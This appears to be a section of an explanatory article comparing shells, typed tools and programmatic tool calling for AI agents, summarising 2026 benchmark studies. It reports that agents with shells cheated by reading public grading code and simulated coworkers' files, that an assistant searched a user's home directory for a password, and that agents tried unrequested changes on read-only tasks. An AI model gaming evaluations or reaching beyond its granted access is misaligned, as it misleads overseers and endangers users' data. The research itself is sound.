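### Programmatic tool calling

In programmatic tool calling, each typed tool appears to the model as a function it can use in a program. To file a supplier's invoices, for example, the model could write:

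```python
for message in list_messages(folder="Inbox"):
    if message.sender == "billing@supplier.example":
        move_message(message.id, "Invoices")
```

The model writes this program once instead of requesting each move separately, and the intermediate results don't have to enter its context. The program has no shell and no other way to act, so every `move_message` call still goes through the adapter. With a limit of 20 moves an hour, the adapter would refuse the 21st. CaMeL runs similar programs but adds labels and policies, which reduce the number of tasks it completes.

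The software that runs the program needs its own protection. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Apple researchers, describes three layers of protection for a test environment of this kind. The first rejects programs that use forbidden libraries or unsafe functions. The second restricts a program's use of files, system calls and memory while it runs, and the third limits its running time and output length.

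Mak and colleagues found that programmatic tool calling always used fewer tokens than ordinary typed calls. Compared with typed calls, its average score was 3.5 points higher in TheAgentCompany, where all of the gain came from Opus 4.8, and 1.5 points lower in APEX-Agents, a difference small enough to be chance. It scored lower than the shell everywhere.

In TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of calls that ran a program succeeded, compared with 93.3% of ordinary typed calls. Each program typically used two typed tools. If each tool succeeded 93.3% of the time independently, both would succeed about 87% of the time, so using two tools does not explain the whole drop. The researchers suggest that models have trouble coordinating several calls and handling errors inside a program. A failed program may already have carried out some of its actions, so the adapter has to log each action separately.

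Newer models may be better at calling tools programmatically. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests. Programmatic calling matched or beat ordinary typed calls for 11 of them. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 72.2% to 82.8%. But it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a much older model, from 81.9% to 55.0%, because GPT-4o often wrote line breaks incorrectly. The tools only returned their arguments, so the test measured whether models wrote the right calls, not whether they could finish a task.

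Programs also helped with long lists. When a request needed 100 separate calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 never produced all of them as ordinary typed calls, but it always produced all of them when it used a program. This would matter for a job like sorting Ines's 500 messages.

### What the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon scores leave out

TheAgentCompany did not come with typed tools for models, so Mak and colleagues built the 60-tool catalogue. None of the tools listed in the appendix runs code, so an agent limited to them could edit a program but not test it. This probably helps explain why the shell's lead was largest in software engineering. APEX-Agents came with its own tools, and the shell's lead there was about a quarter as large. But the two benchmarks also involve different work, so the study cannot show how much a better catalogue would have helped.

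Task scores measure how many of a task's requirements the agent met, not whether it caused harm, so an agent could get full marks and still send a file to the wrong person. The study did not test prompt injection either.

According to the appendix that covers the catalogue, agents with a shell cheated during the study's development. They took answers from the benchmark's public grading code, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. Ines's assistant did something similar when it searched her home directory for a password. For the reported runs, the researchers blocked access to the grading code and encrypted the coworkers' information. Without those measures, the cheating could have raised the shell's scores.

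The researchers recommend a shell where a company can isolate arbitrary code, and programmatic tool calling where security rules require a fixed catalogue of tools. For a task that uses Ines's mailbox, isolating the code is not enough, because the login would still work from inside the sandbox. The researchers warn that their recommendations may not carry over to later models, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already available when the paper appeared.

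### Other measurements from 2026

Bechard and colleagues compared shells with ready-made typed tools on 729 tasks in three business systems. They also examined the 444 tasks of a kind the typed tools could handle. Finally, they tested an agent with no shell and only one tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which could send any request to the system. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the four main models completed.

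| Interface | Sonnet 4.6, all tasks | Opus 4.6, all tasks | Sonnet 4.6, 444 tasks | Opus 4.6, 444 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made typed tools | 32.9% | 39.2% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Shell | 72.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| One general request tool | 73.5% | 79.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

Missing tools therefore explain roughly half of the typed tools' deficit. Much of the rest came from tools that let the agent set only some of a record's fields. The general request tool did as well as the shell and cost less. With Sonnet 4.6, it cost $0.15 per task, compared with $0.56 for the shell. So on these tasks, the agents benefited mainly from being able to send any request and had little need for the shell itself.

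A general web request tool has the same defect as `execute_sql`, because its fields can express almost anything. But ordinary code can check a web request's method and address more easily than it can analyse a shell command. Ines's developer could offer a general tool for reading a project tracker and keep narrow typed operations for changing it.

Bechard and colleagues also checked for one kind of harm, unrequested changes. On tasks that asked only for information, agents with a shell tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for agents with typed tools. In one task, the agent only had to read a token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace it. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, and the tasks included no attacks.

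Differences in cost are harder to attribute to typed tools. Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents one task on GitHub and varied the model, the program around it and the interface. In 13 paired comparisons, typed tools cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as commands, and failures were about equally common with both. The choice of program had a steadier effect on cost. Five programs cost 5 to 28 times as much as two simpler ones, even when all seven used only commands. Mak and colleagues used one program throughout, so their costs might be quite different with another.

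### Tasks that lose little

The loss from typed tools depends heavily on the kind of work. These figures from Bechard and colleagues are averages over four models:

| Task | Typed tools | Shell | What the typed tools offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create records in ERPNext, a business system | 64.9% | 64.1% | General operations for every type of record |
| Search a ServiceNow knowledge base | 87.5% | 87.5% | No tool that returned the requested information, so agents used about 28 times as many tokens as with a shell |
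| Delete, cancel or disable ERPNext records | 50.0% | 96.6% | No delete operation |
| Fill in ServiceNow forms | 2.0% | 89.0% | Some forms missing, and few fields on others |
| Order from the ServiceNow catalogue | 0.0% | 96.1% | No ordering operation |

The knowledge-base figures come from only ten tasks, so they are weak evidence that typed tools suit such searches. In Mak and colleagues' study, the choice of interface mattered least in corporate law, where all five interfaces scored about the same. Typed tools seem to lose little usefulness when the work is mainly reading and judging documents, or when a few operations cover the whole task. They lose much more when the agent has to run code, combine many records or set a field that the catalogue omits.

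Many of Ines's requests, such as summarising unread mail, filing a message or reserving an hour for the dentist, need only a few operations. None of these studies reports separate results for ordinary mailbox and calendar work, so the small loss of usefulness there is inferred from other tasks.

Her question about unanswered clients is harder to answer with typed tools, but it does not require a shell with access to her mailbox. The mail adapter could copy the relevant senders and dates into a sandbox with no network or mail login, where the agent could analyse them with a shell. Agents with both typed tools and a shell did about as well as those with a shell alone, which is encouraging, but in TheAgentCompany the shell could also reach the office services directly. None of these studies tested an agent whose shell could only process data while typed tools controlled all access to the services.
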